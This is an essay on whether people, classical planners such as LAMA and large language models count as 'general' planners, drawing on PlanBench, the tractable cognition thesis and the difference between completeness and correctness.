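People are useful planners without being fully general ones. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a human baseline for the Blocksworld problems in PlanBench. Fifty people each received the rules, a worked example, and one problem chosen at random from the 600 given to the language models. Of these people, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although participants were not asked for short plans.

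That was more than twice GPT-4's success rate of 35%, but more than one person in five failed on a problem with at most five blocks. A classical planner solves all of these problems almost instantly. The sample was small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 87%. The participants also had no special training and only one attempt, and an expert with a pencil would surely do better. Still, nobody concludes from the 11 failures that human brains can't plan.

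There is also a theoretical reason to think people are not general planners. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues that minds can compute only tractable functions, because brains are finite and must act in time. A theory that people solve an intractable problem for all inputs must therefore be wrong or apply only to a narrower set of inputs.

One version of the tractable cognition thesis equates "tractable" with polynomial time. Van Rooij finds this too strict and prefers fixed-parameter tractability. People may solve an NP-hard problem well as long as the parameter that makes it hard stays small in the situations they meet. For example, someone planning a day of errands may have hundreds of possible actions but only a few that interfere with one another.

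If the thesis is right and planning in general is intractable, no human mind can decide plan existence for every problem. The thesis is an argument about which theories of the mind are plausible, and no experiment has directly measured such a limit. But someone who accepts the complexity argument against transformers can hardly exempt brains, which also have limited memory and processing speed.

Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. With unlimited paper and time, a person who never made a mistake could carry out the halving procedure by hand and decide whether any STRIPS problem has a plan. This idealised person is general in the same way as a complete planner.

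### Why critics still prefer classical planners

The comparison so far treats all failures alike, and critics have good reason to object. LAMA fails on a solvable problem only when it has too little time or memory, so its user can run the same program again on a larger computer.

No comparable guarantee exists for a trained language model. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will produce them. A trained model may fail with most of its token budget unused, as the models in *The Illusion of Thinking* did when they reasoned less on harder puzzles. Using more tokens may not help either, as *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* found for structural enumeration.

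The two kinds of system also fail differently. A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, so its user knows that it has failed. A language model may return a convincing plan that contains an impossible action, and the user finds out only by checking. LAMA can also prove that no plan exists by searching every reachable state, whereas a language model may answer that no plan exists only because it failed to find one.

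A classical planner's behaviour follows from its code, so it does not depend on whether a problem resembles something in a training set. Renaming the objects and actions, which lowered language models' scores, does not affect the planner.

### What the guarantees are worth

These are real advantages, but a complete planner may be no more useful in practice than an incomplete one if its guarantee requires unlimited resources. Finding a 128-bit encryption key from a message and its encrypted version can be written as a logical formula, and Bylander's encoding turns that formula into a planning problem with a fairly short plan. LAMA is guaranteed to solve it eventually, but trying every key at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, far longer than the age of the universe.

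Completeness is also easy to obtain. Suppose a language model samples its tokens at random, every token always has at least some minimum chance of being chosen, and a checker rejects invalid plans. If the model keeps trying, it will eventually produce any plan that fits within its output limit, but so will a program that lists actions at random. A more useful way to guarantee completeness is to start LAMA if the model hasn't produced a valid plan within ten minutes. This combination is complete for the same reason as FF, which follows its restricted search with a full one.

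Correctness is easier to ensure than completeness, because a plan that passes a checker is as reliable as one from the classical planner LAMA. Checking a plan of practical length takes a fraction of a second.

Checking does not help when the answer is that no plan exists. Anyone can verify a plan, but unless NP = PSPACE, some unsolvable problems have no short proof that they are unsolvable. The critics are right about this case, because a complete search that finishes without finding a plan proves that none exists, while a model's answer does not.

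### Three senses of "general"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three standards.

| Meaning of "general" | What meets it |
|---|---|
| Correct on every problem, with limited time and memory | Nothing |
| Correct on every problem, given as much time and memory as it needs | LAMA and other complete planners; an agent that reliably runs one; some transformer with a growing context window, according to Li and Wang's proof |
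| Successful on a wide range of practical problems | The best classical planners; recent reasoning models; people, mostly on smaller problems |

The reply that no practical planner is fully general uses the first meaning. It is correct, and it refutes any argument that rejects transformers merely because they fail on some problems. It does not answer a critic who uses the second meaning, because LAMA meets that standard and no released language model is known to meet it on its own.

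Critics need the second meaning to show that transformers are inferior to classical planners in principle. The proofs support that conclusion only for a single forward pass or a system with a fixed amount of memory. The critics' remaining argument is that nobody has shown that training finds the weights that Li and Wang proved to exist. That argument concerns learning and reliability.

Claims about usefulness need the third meaning, and only tests can settle them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more competition problems than LAMA, which is good evidence that it plans over a wide range of domains. Such claims have to state the range, because a system can be general enough for one purpose but not for another. A delivery company that can check each plan and retry may accept a model that usually succeeds, but an engineer who has to prove that a control system can never reach a dangerous state needs a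 complete search that finishes.
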